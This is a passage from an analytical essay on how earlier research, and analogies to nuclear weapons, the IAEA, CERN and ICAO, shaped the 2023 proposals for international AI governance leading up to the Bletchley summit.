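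The charge is stronger against the earlier work that the 2023 insiders used. Of the six earlier works that the two papers cite on AI and relations between states, two are about the atomic bomb. Dewey's case for a joint project, Stafford and Trager's model and Baker's study of verification also draw on nuclear history. These writers generally used that history with care, and several drew discouraging lessons from it, but each study made comparing AI to nuclear weapons look more natural.

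Politicians and executives did not need encouragement to compare AI with the bomb, though, because the comparison is an easy way to convey both danger and urgency. In one official progress report, Hogarth praised the taskforce's director for his "'General Groves' energy", a reference to the head of the Manhattan Project, and in the next he quoted the nuclear pioneer John von Neumann.

By August 2023 researchers were among those arguing against the nuclear comparison. Trager and colleagues preferred other models. They argued that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, so they offer little guidance on inspecting the leading powers. They also argued that referring violations to the Security Council is highly political and too slow for the pace of AI. In October Nabil (2023) asked the UN's advisers in *Global AI Governance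 and the UN* to consider how AI differs from nuclear energy and what the differences mean for regulating AI.

*International AI Institutions* warns that proposals based on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much international politics has changed. The United States has come to prefer non-binding agreements to treaties, for example, and some trends suggest that international organisations matter less than they used to. This criticism applies to nearly all the models, including agencies copied from aviation as well as those copied from the IAEA. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had taken the reluctance of states seriously in 2018, when they recommended starting with an informal forum, but the 2023 papers did not cite this work.

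### The debate without the earlier research

The main proposals would arguably have appeared without the earlier research. The IAEA, the IPCC and CERN were famous long before anyone applied them to AI, and a politician who wanted inspections, expert reports or a shared laboratory would think of them quickly. Several of the ideas had also existed for years and only drew attention in 2023. Altman had been blogging about the dangers of machine intelligence since 2015, Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, and the UN's plan for an advisory body dated from 2020.

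The timing and detail of the 2023 proposals suggest that earlier research informed them. The paper by Ho and colleagues came out less than two months after OpenAI's post. A group starting from nothing in May would have found it hard to compare four institutions and their precedents as carefully in that time. Shavit's scheme for checking training runs appeared in March, before most of the calls for an agency, and must have taken shape earlier. The certification scheme also needed people who knew both how AI companies work and how ICAO audits a country. Such people had come together in the years before 2023, and some had taken jobs at the companies.

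Both arguments are sound, because they concern different parts of the debate. Without the earlier research, people would probably still have called for an agency, a panel and a laboratory in the spring of 2023, and journalists would have reported those calls in much the same words. The detailed work on compute and certification would have come later, perhaps after the Bletchley summit. The delay might have mattered little to governments that year, since they adopted neither certification nor checks on computing power at Bletchley. They chose a scientific report and national testing, the options that required the least agreement between states.
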